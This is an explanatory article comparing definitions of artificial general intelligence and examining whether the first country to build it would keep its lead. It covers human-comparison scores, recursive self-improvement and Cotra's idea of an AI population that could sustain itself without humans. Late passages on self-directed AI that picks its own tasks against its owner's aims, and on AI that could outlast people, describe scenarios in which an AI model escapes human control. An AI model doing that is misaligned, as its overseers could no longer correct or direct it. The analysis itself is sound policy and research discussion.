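# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence and Whether the First Country to Reach It Would Keep Extending Its Lead

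## The term AGI and the claim that the first country to build it stays ahead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreement on the exact threshold. METR's *AGI*, a short background paper from a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes a hypothetical system at or above human level on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks" and notes that definitions vary. Several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek, have said they intend to build AGI.

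In foreign policy, the term AGI often comes with the claim that the first country to build it would pull ahead of every other and stay there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this idea has taken hold in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues consider such a race dangerous and see little sign so far that China is determined to race.

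The claim that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead usually assumes that AI can improve AI. The common definition of AGI does not include that ability. So whether the claim is true depends partly on how AI progress works and partly on how people define AGI.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed technology of building things molecule by molecule with machines that can also copy themselves. Gubrud worried mainly that such machines would let a country multiply its arsenal in days, and that rivals would feel pressed to build or strike first. He thought advanced AI could create the same danger. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that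 rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Such systems did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

That definition does not include self-improvement, which Gubrud discussed separately as a "likelihood". He wrote that human-level systems could work as engineers on their own improvement, outdo humans and set off an explosion of intelligence. He also thought that faster technological progress would magnify the differences between nations, but he doubted that any nation would gain a decisive lead. He reasoned that the cost rises more steeply the earlier a country wants to arrive, so even an all-out effort would gain a few years at most,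 and countries that could not afford one might still arrive not far behind. Nuclear deterrence would continue in the meantime. He made this argument about nanotechnology, but held that most of his points also applied to AI. His paper therefore contains both the mechanism behind today's race claim and a reason to doubt it.

The name spread from a second, later coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he knew that title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel recalled that the term lacked "a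 certain pizazz" but was the best suggestion he got. He preferred it to "strong AI", partly because that name made everyone else's systems sound weak and partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about machines having minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only later, and Legg also seems to have been unaware of it at the time. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his coinage to 2001 and says that he did not know of the earlier use.

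The term AGI caught on because some researchers were unhappy with how narrow AI research had become. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that they thought the field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, where the program Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone doing the narrower work. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented AGI as a name for a body of research that didn't have one.

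Its definition, unlike Gubrud's, included a measure of self-direction. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI would have some "self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solve complex problems in varied settings, and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Neither definition required a system to build better AI.

The meaning has since narrowed. Mitchell notes that machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, and that common definitions dropped the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Some scientists reject the concept altogether. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict, and that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

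### Basic concepts

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind. They reserve the term for a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. They define AGI as a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, but they expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. Because it would be software, its owner could copy it, including its memories, as often as the available chips allowed.

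People in the field call those chips, and the time they spend running, *compute*. Developers need it to train, run and experiment on AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these factors gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten more years at that rate would increase it ten-billion-fold, though they stress how uncertain each factor is.

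*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. A mild form is plausibly under way already, since developers use models to produce training data for later models. In the strongest form, AI would do all the research. An *intelligence explosion* would be a large, rapid rise in capability driven by this feedback. The feedback does not guarantee an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

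Three more terms describe what a leader might gain. A *first-mover advantage* is any lead that comes from being first. It may be temporary, as when rivals copy a company's new product within a year. A *compounding lead* is one that grows because being ahead helps the leader advance faster than its rivals. A *decisive strategic advantage*, the strongest of the three, is an advantage large enough to permit complete domination of the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this debate.

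American companies lead in AI in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks. AI systems have meanwhile proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, and *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. China is close behind. On December 3, its best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best proprietary models by 93 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

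### The race claim in five steps

Spelled out, the claim that the first country would stay ahead runs like this:

1. One country reaches AGI before the others.
2. Its AGI does AI research.
3. That research keeps accelerating.
4. The gap between the leader and its rivals widens.
5. The wider gap becomes lasting power.

The conclusion needs all five steps, but the leader still gains something if the later ones fail. If the research speeds up for a while and then levels off, the first country has had a first-mover advantage, perhaps a valuable one. If the gap keeps widening but never gives that country control over anyone else, it has a compounding lead without a decisive strategic advantage. The boldest versions of the claim, from Bostrom and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner among others, concern the first to reach superintelligence, and getting there from AGI requires the middle steps.

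A definition of AGI settles very little about which country will build it first or whether that country will stay ahead. Once a definition fixes a threshold, somebody will cross it first, barring a tie, but who does so, when and by what margin are facts about the world. The answer may also change with the threshold. Mollick's working definition is an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do on a computer, while Gubrud's also covers work in mines and aircraft, so different countries could be first to meet each one. These systems are also mostly built by companies rather than countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. "A country reaches AGI" is therefore shorthand for one of its firms reaching it, and that the state can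 direct the system or keep it at home is a further assumption.

The ability to do AI research comes closest to following from a definition of AGI, because AI research is mostly cognitive work. But it follows only if the definition sets a high enough bar. The median human cannot do machine-learning research, so an AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it might not be able to either, and "most cognitive tasks" allows for that exception. For its own purposes, METR uses a stricter definition, AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including months-long projects. It is nearly safe to infer that such an AI could do AI research, but its owner would still have to set it to work on AI and give it the compute for experiments.

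METR points out that systems short of AGI may automate a large part of AI research. The feedback loop of AI improving AI would then begin before any country had reached AGI, and reaching it first would matter less than the race claim implies. Some definitions avoid this problem by making self-improvement a requirement for AGI. An AGI then improves AI by definition, but AGI is also harder to reach, and the definition doesn't establish how fast the improvement would go or how long it would last.

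If AGI is defined only by comparing machines with people, whether progress would keep accelerating after AGI is an empirical question. A system could exist for years without an intelligence explosion and still be an AGI. Genewein and colleagues observe that even if AI did all the thinking, training runs, experiments and chipmaking would still take time, energy and money, and that systems that train repeatedly on their own output often plateau or degrade. They also hold that nobody can rule out continued acceleration.

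Even if research keeps accelerating, the gap need not widen, because rivals may be accelerating too, or copying. People may also disagree about whether the leader is pulling away because they measure the gap differently. If a follower stays exactly three months behind while progress speeds up, the *time lag* is constant, but the *capability ratio*, how many times better the leader's systems are, rises because more progress happens in each three-month period.

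A definition of AGI helps least with the last step of the argument, from a wider gap to lasting power. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such efforts even by a superintelligence, and that others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. This step requires more now than it did in 1997 because the term has narrowed. Gubrud's AGI could by definition run factories and fight battles. An AGI that matches people at computer work need not be able to do either, so a country that had one would still have to turn its designs and plans into weapons, goods and working institutions before a rival did the same.

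## Defining AGI as matching human ability across cognitive tasks

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people. Testing a system against such a definition requires choosing which people to compare it with, which tasks to use, and how to combine the results. Researchers have made these choices differently, and the choices affect whether a system that counts as AGI could do AI research. This matters for the claim that the first country to reach AGI would keep extending its lead.

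### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and replaces the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, meaning whether it reaches that standard on one clearly defined set of tasks or on a wide range of non-physical ones. The examples below come from the paper and mostly date from 2023.

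| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
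| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess program Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To be Competent at machine-learning research, a system would have to match the median person who can do such research, which is a much higher standard than matching the median adult.

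To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI is closest to what most other people mean by AGI.

The cognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general, but AGI doesn't require it. A system that can do the cognitive tasks counts as AGI even if no one has put it to use.

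Morris and colleagues describe a scale of autonomy on which AI goes from a tool to a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and finally an agent that acts alone. They separate autonomy from ability because greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. They compare this to a car that can drive itself anywhere, which someone may still want to drive to learn, for fun, or because the sensors have failed. The owner of a very capable AI might likewise let it act only when asked. The risks depend on both ability and autonomy, since the same model poses different risks as a consultant and as an agent.

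So a country could have AGI in this sense without having a system that directs its own research. Morris and colleagues mention a possible "substantial geopolitical/military advantage" for the first nation to reach superintelligence, which is three levels above Competent AGI.

The grid cannot yet be used as a test because Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks belong in it and how many a system must pass. They guess only that the share will be very high but below 100%. Two people can therefore accept the framework and still disagree about whether a 2026 model is a Competent AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions, finds the framework clear about generality and autonomy. It also argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that the lack of a set procedure for revisions leaves them to the laboratory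 that wrote the framework. The grid has only two columns, narrow and general, whereas *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in several steps.

### OpenAI's charter

One of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the relevant tasks are those with economic value. A system must also be able to direct itself, though OpenAI did not specify to what degree.

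Morris and colleagues like that economic value offers a yardstick and doesn't depend on how a system works inside. But they point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Law or custom might also keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of, in which case its economic value would understate its ability. It is also unclear whether the definition covers manual labour, much of which is economically valuable. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

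"Levels of AGI" places the threshold in OpenAI's charter at about Exceptional AGI, so a system could be a Competent AGI and still fall two levels short of it. A system that met the threshold could probably do AI research, which is highly paid work.

### The Hendrycks score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities, and scores this comparison numerically. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below that, and many narrow skills at the bottom.

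Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities, gave each one 10% of the total score, and divided that 10% among narrower skills. For example, an AI's ability to store new long-term memories is worth up to 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A tester might ask the AI to summarise the end of a novel draft it saw the day before. People can grade the AI by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game than one from a fixed set of questions, which companies can train on, but two graders may arrive at different totals.

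| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

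The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores on their website in August 2026. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the GPT-5 score to mean that AI was already halfway to AGI and that mostly ordinary research and engineering remained. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added to the article that newer models had made him more confident.

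It is risky to read the score as "halfway" to AGI, because that would be right only if every point were about equally hard to gain. GPT-5 gained ten points over its predecessor in mathematics and reading but none in storing memories. The points also depend on a weighting that Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many reasonable choices.

The score also leaves out most of what an AI researcher knows, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test basic cognitive abilities rather than specialised professional knowledge and skills. They warn that the result does not directly predict how much work AI could automate. A system could score 100% and still need training before it was useful in an AI laboratory, though its working long-term memory would allow it to learn.

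### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier tests covered too little of human cognition and lacked a solid comparison with people. Their 2026 framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties. Mathematics and speed, each worth a tenth of the Hendrycks score, are not among the ten faculties, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed as well.

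The testing has three stages:

1. Testers give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
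3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of those people the AI outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score. An AI below the human median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. An AI above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real settings. An AI at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

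The paper illustrated its framework with hypothetical systems because many of the tests did not yet exist. The largest gaps were in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The framework describes how to determine whether a system is an AGI, but no one can use it to reach an answer until those gaps are filled.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole AI system rather than the model alone, since people use the whole system. A modern AI product combines a model with instructions, search tools, a store of notes and sometimes other models. They acknowledge that these additions can make a system look cleverer, as a calculator does for a person. For example, a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if it can search the internet. The software around a model can also greatly change its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports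 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

### The case for a human yardstick

People who favour these definitions argue that they make it possible to check claims about AGI. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test. If AGI is defined by human ability, Morris and colleagues say, a critic can refute such a claim by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

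Like Gubrud's, these definitions do not require a machine to be conscious or built like a brain. Testers can therefore avoid a set of philosophical disputes, and the definitions will not become obsolete when engineers change how they build AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans are the natural reference point because they are the only existing example of general intelligence.

### Which humans?

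The same AI system could match human ability under some definitions and fall short under others, because they differ in the skills they include and the people they use for comparison. If the task were designing a machine-learning experiment, Levels of AGI would compare the AI with people who can design one. A sample like Burnell and colleagues' would compare it with high-school graduates, few of whom could, so beating the median would prove little. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out such specialised skills, while OpenAI's charter points to people who do the work for a living. An even stricter definition, among those collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to exceed "the smartest humans" at all human cognitive skills.

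In the mathematical paper *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human level" has no definite meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks on which to compare them. Burnell and colleagues' procedure answers this objection well by specifying a population, a set of tasks and the tools, so that a result such as "better than 60% of this sample on these tasks" has a definite meaning.

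The choice of sample and tasks is still somewhat arbitrary, though, and this could matter in a contest between countries. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and the topics include American history. A Chinese model might lose points for not knowing things that few of its users need.

The human standard can also be higher than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on their test represents someone who has mastered every area tested, rather than an ordinary person with a degree. Few people would meet the standard of beating the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, but if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it in all ten. The true figure is higher because human abilities tend to go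 together, but it is still well under half, so many people whom everyone considers generally intelligent would fall short.

### What an average can hide

A system that is perfect in nine of the ten Hendrycks domains but scores zero in the tenth, long-term memory, would score 90% overall, because each domain counts for 10%. If an AGI also had to score at least 50% in every domain, that system would fail, while one scoring 60% in every domain would pass. If the first system were American and the second Chinese, the United States would have the higher overall score, but only China would have reached AGI under the minimum rule.

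Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their total score can mislead. They write that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores. Developers often make up for missing memory by giving a model very long texts to work from, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is costly and breaks down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. The weakness would matter in AI research because projects often require such experience.

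*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a strict alternative, in which a system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, judged by its worst result in each family. Its AGI level also requires self-improvement. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers a score based only on the weakest domain too blunt, because it doesn't change until that domain improves. His compromise is to raise each score to a power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak domains lower the result more. When *p* is 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati's final measure is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

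The system with nine perfect domains and no memory scores a little under 40% with this method instead of 90%, while the system with 60% in everything still scores 60%. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops to 24% from the 58% it has in Fourati's version of the scores. He argues that the lower figures are more realistic because they are closer to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. That is weak support, since percentages on different tests have no reason to match. His better argument is that abilities depend on each other, so strength in one can't fully make up for the lack of another.

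Morris and colleagues reply that people's abilities are uneven too, and we still call people generally intelligent. That is a good reason not to require perfect balance, but it doesn't excuse a complete gap like the one in the example, because a person who could form no new memories would be severely impaired.

More recent models are also uneven in a subtler way, in that the best ones can do nearly all of a set of easy tasks but not reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. When any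 success within a group was enough, they scored 100%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

A definition of AGI based on a system's best performance would mostly ignore occasional elementary mistakes. These mistakes would matter to a country that wanted its AI to run long projects unsupervised, because one of them can spoil weeks of later work.

### Is there one general ability in AI?

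Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense than AI researchers do. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. In studies of people, one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. If AI had no similar common factor, a single AGI score would combine abilities that have little to do with each other.

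Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor of ability by treating AI models as people and benchmarks as mental tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation in scores. In a comparison of periods using four benchmarks, that share peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024. It fell to 64% for those from September 2024 onward, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Some of the newer models seemed better at working through hard problems, and others at recalling a broad range of facts.

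The last group contained only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a split. The earlier figure may be too high, because later models were better than early ones at everything, which makes abilities look connected even if they improved for separate reasons. Krakauer also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They concluded that it reflected achievement rather than intelligence, since the models' results looked more like accumulated knowledge than skill at solving new problems.

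The human-comparison definition doesn't depend on whether there is a general factor in models' scores. A general factor describes how scores vary across a population of models, whereas the definition concerns whether one model can do what people can. A model could match people in all ten domains even if its abilities had ten unrelated causes.

The factor matters more for the race. If AI abilities rise and fall together, a country that is ahead in one is probably ahead in AI research too. If they are becoming less correlated, one country could lead in mathematical reasoning while another led in vision or reliability, and no single country would be ahead overall.

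### Are humans general?

Majumdar's second objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on a human sample, is that humans are not general in any formal sense. They are good at tasks their environment and culture have prepared them for, but they fail at others that are trivial for a machine, such as arithmetic on a huge scale. In his mathematical treatment, a system is general only relative to a stated collection of tasks, a measure of success, and limits on time and computing. A small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as general.

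This objection is right about the word "general", but it matters less for the definitions themselves. Morris and colleagues want tests built from tasks that people value, and none of the frameworks requires success at every conceivable problem. They measure something closer to "human-range" intelligence. This is useful to measure because the work a country might use AI for, in jobs, laboratories and armies, is all work that people have been able to do.

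However, how closely an AI matches the range of human abilities is a poor guide to its strategic importance. An AI loses points on the Hendrycks score if it can't keep a beat or judge which of two notes is higher, though neither skill helps anyone design chips or train models. A country could gain a large advantage from a system that excels at research but lacks these musical skills, even though the system would not be an AGI by this measure. Hendrycks and colleagues list an AI that can carry out all of AI research without people as a separate type, and they note that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI.

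## Defining AGI by self-improvement and self-direction

Some researchers think that to count as AGI, a system should not only match human performance but also learn new skills quickly, choose its own tasks, or make better AI. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a program that masters chess by playing against itself is learning, but it doesn't choose to take up another game. A self-directed assistant might run a business for years without improving any AI. Only the ability to make better AI bears directly on the claim that the first country to reach AGI would keep extending its lead, although an AI that did research unsupervised would also need some of the other two abilities.

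### Learning new skills

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by the skills it already has. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition, which accounts for a system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other ten million. The first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of this idea.

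Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". This is AI that can learn to outperform people at any important task people do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. It doesn't need these skills in advance. They argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating on a few tasks than by attempting many. Like Majumdar, they also argue that humans are not truly general.

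They also argue that learning is easier to measure than performance, because a tester can time how fast a system adapts, whereas a performance-based definition needs an ever-growing list of tests. This is only partly right, because someone still has to decide which tasks the system should learn. "Anything important" is no easier to list than the "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, which they criticise for the same problem.

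Fast learning would help an AI with research, where projects last for weeks and run into problems that nobody trained it for. But fast learning is different from self-improvement. A system that learns a new programming language in an hour has become more useful, but it may take just as long to learn the next one.

### Choosing its own tasks

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as AI that is autonomous, learns efficiently, and can do roughly all human intellectual work at least as well as the top experts. He classes AI that does most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy as partial AGI. A full AGI could run a company or do original research with no help or oversight. Aguirre acknowledges that no person has this type of intelligence, which is closer to what a large group of leading experts would have if they could combine their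 minds.

Song-Chun Zhu, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, requires a deeper kind of self-direction. In his Tong Test, a system has to generate its own tasks from its own values. An owner could give Aguirre's AGI the goal of running a company, and it would work out the rest. An AI that met Zhu's standard might mop up a spilled drink without being asked, because it cared about people's safety.

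A government might not want a more self-directed AGI. An AI that picks its own tasks may not pick the ones that would help the country win a race, so it could give its owner less power than an obedient one would.

### Making better AI

The idea that AI could improve AI is older than the term AGI. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

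The first part of this argument is sound because Good defines the machine as better than everyone at every intellectual task, which includes designing machines. But that definition describes superintelligence, and a machine that only matches people at most tasks might not match them at designing machines.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, avoided this gap by defining AI by the job it does. In 2021 he proposed the term PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes him as defining it as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA can be one system or a collection, so a group of specialised AIs could qualify even if none of them was generally intelligent. A country could therefore have PASTA without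 having AGI.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes self-improvement part of the definition of AGI and gives a formula for it. The scale grades a system from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, including autonomy, planning, memory and self-revision, and combines the grades into a capability score. The score is a weighted geometric mean, so a system that never revised itself would score 0 even if it matched people at everything else.

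The self-improvement coefficient is

κ = d*C* / d*R*

where *R* is the total cost of the resources used so far, such as computing and the time of human operators. In words, κ is the gain in capability per unit of resources. If a system's score rises from 0.60 to 0.66 while it uses $2 million of resources, its κ averages 0.03 per million dollars. Chojecki's levels use the coefficient like this:

| Level | Self-improvement | Some of the other requirements |
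|---|---|---|
| AAI-2: Self-Improving AI | κ above zero for seven days in a row in at least one domain | Keep at least 80% of its score for a week without human repairs while the software around it changes |
| AAI-3: "Baby AGI" | κ at or above a preset minimum in several domains | Find and install a new kind of tool, and do better because of it |
| AAI-4: Full AGI | κ stays at or above the minimum across domains | Match human professionals in every family of tasks, at a competitive cost |

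On this scale, self-improvement starts two levels below AGI.

Under this formula, a follower with enough chips could outpace a leader whose AI was better at improving itself, because the speed of improvement over time is κ multiplied by the rate of spending. If two countries have equally efficient systems but one spends twice as much on them, that country's AI will improve twice as fast.

A high κ does not show that the AI caused the improvement, since human engineers may have made the changes. To account for this, Chojecki's grade for self-revision compares the system with a frozen copy. In his example, an AI adds a new search index and its test result rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80. The change gets credit for the difference, 0.04. If the AI did 90% of the work of proposing, making and checking the change, the credit falls to 0.036.

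Even a high grade on all of this would not amount to an intelligence explosion. A steady κ means steady returns, and Full AGI doesn't require returns to grow. The score also can't go above 1, so no system can improve at a fixed minimum rate forever. With a κ of 0.03 per million dollars, a system starting from zero would reach 1 after about $33 million. Chojecki offers a stretched version of the score to reduce this problem. He also proves that a Baby AGI will eventually become superintelligent if it improves fast enough, but people disagree about whether real systems would improve that fast.

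### An AI population that needs no people

The most demanding milestone comes from Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risks. In early 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AGI is a vague term that "practically begs to be watered down", and proposed watching instead for a "completely self-sufficient AI population". She meant a set of AI systems, with all the chips, robots and factories they rely on, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

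Such a population would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct buildings to house the chips. As old materials and energy sources ran out, it would have to invent replacements. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

Cotra's milestone depends on what people do with AI as well as on what AI can do. If people kept control of the physical work at power plants, the AIs might be unable to survive alone even though they had the necessary skills. Cotra thinks this is an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work almost as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

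Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency does not require the AIs to become more intelligent. She expects they would, but she leaves out an intelligence explosion to keep the threshold low. For a country, self-sufficiency would be much harder to achieve than AGI. Today's chip industry is spread over many countries, so the leading country would have to rebuild much of it at home or control it abroad.

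### What "recursive self-improvement" means

In a July 2026 note, METR found that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. All of them mean that what AI can do feeds back into how AI improves, but they disagree about how strong this feedback must be. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback. The writer Lambert reserves the term for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for AI that can design and develop its successor without people.

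An AI company could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. If its engineers use AI to write code a little faster, and use that code to train the next model, the company has a feedback loop, but progress may barely speed up. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, for example 12 months, then nine, then six. That could happen while people still made the main decisions.

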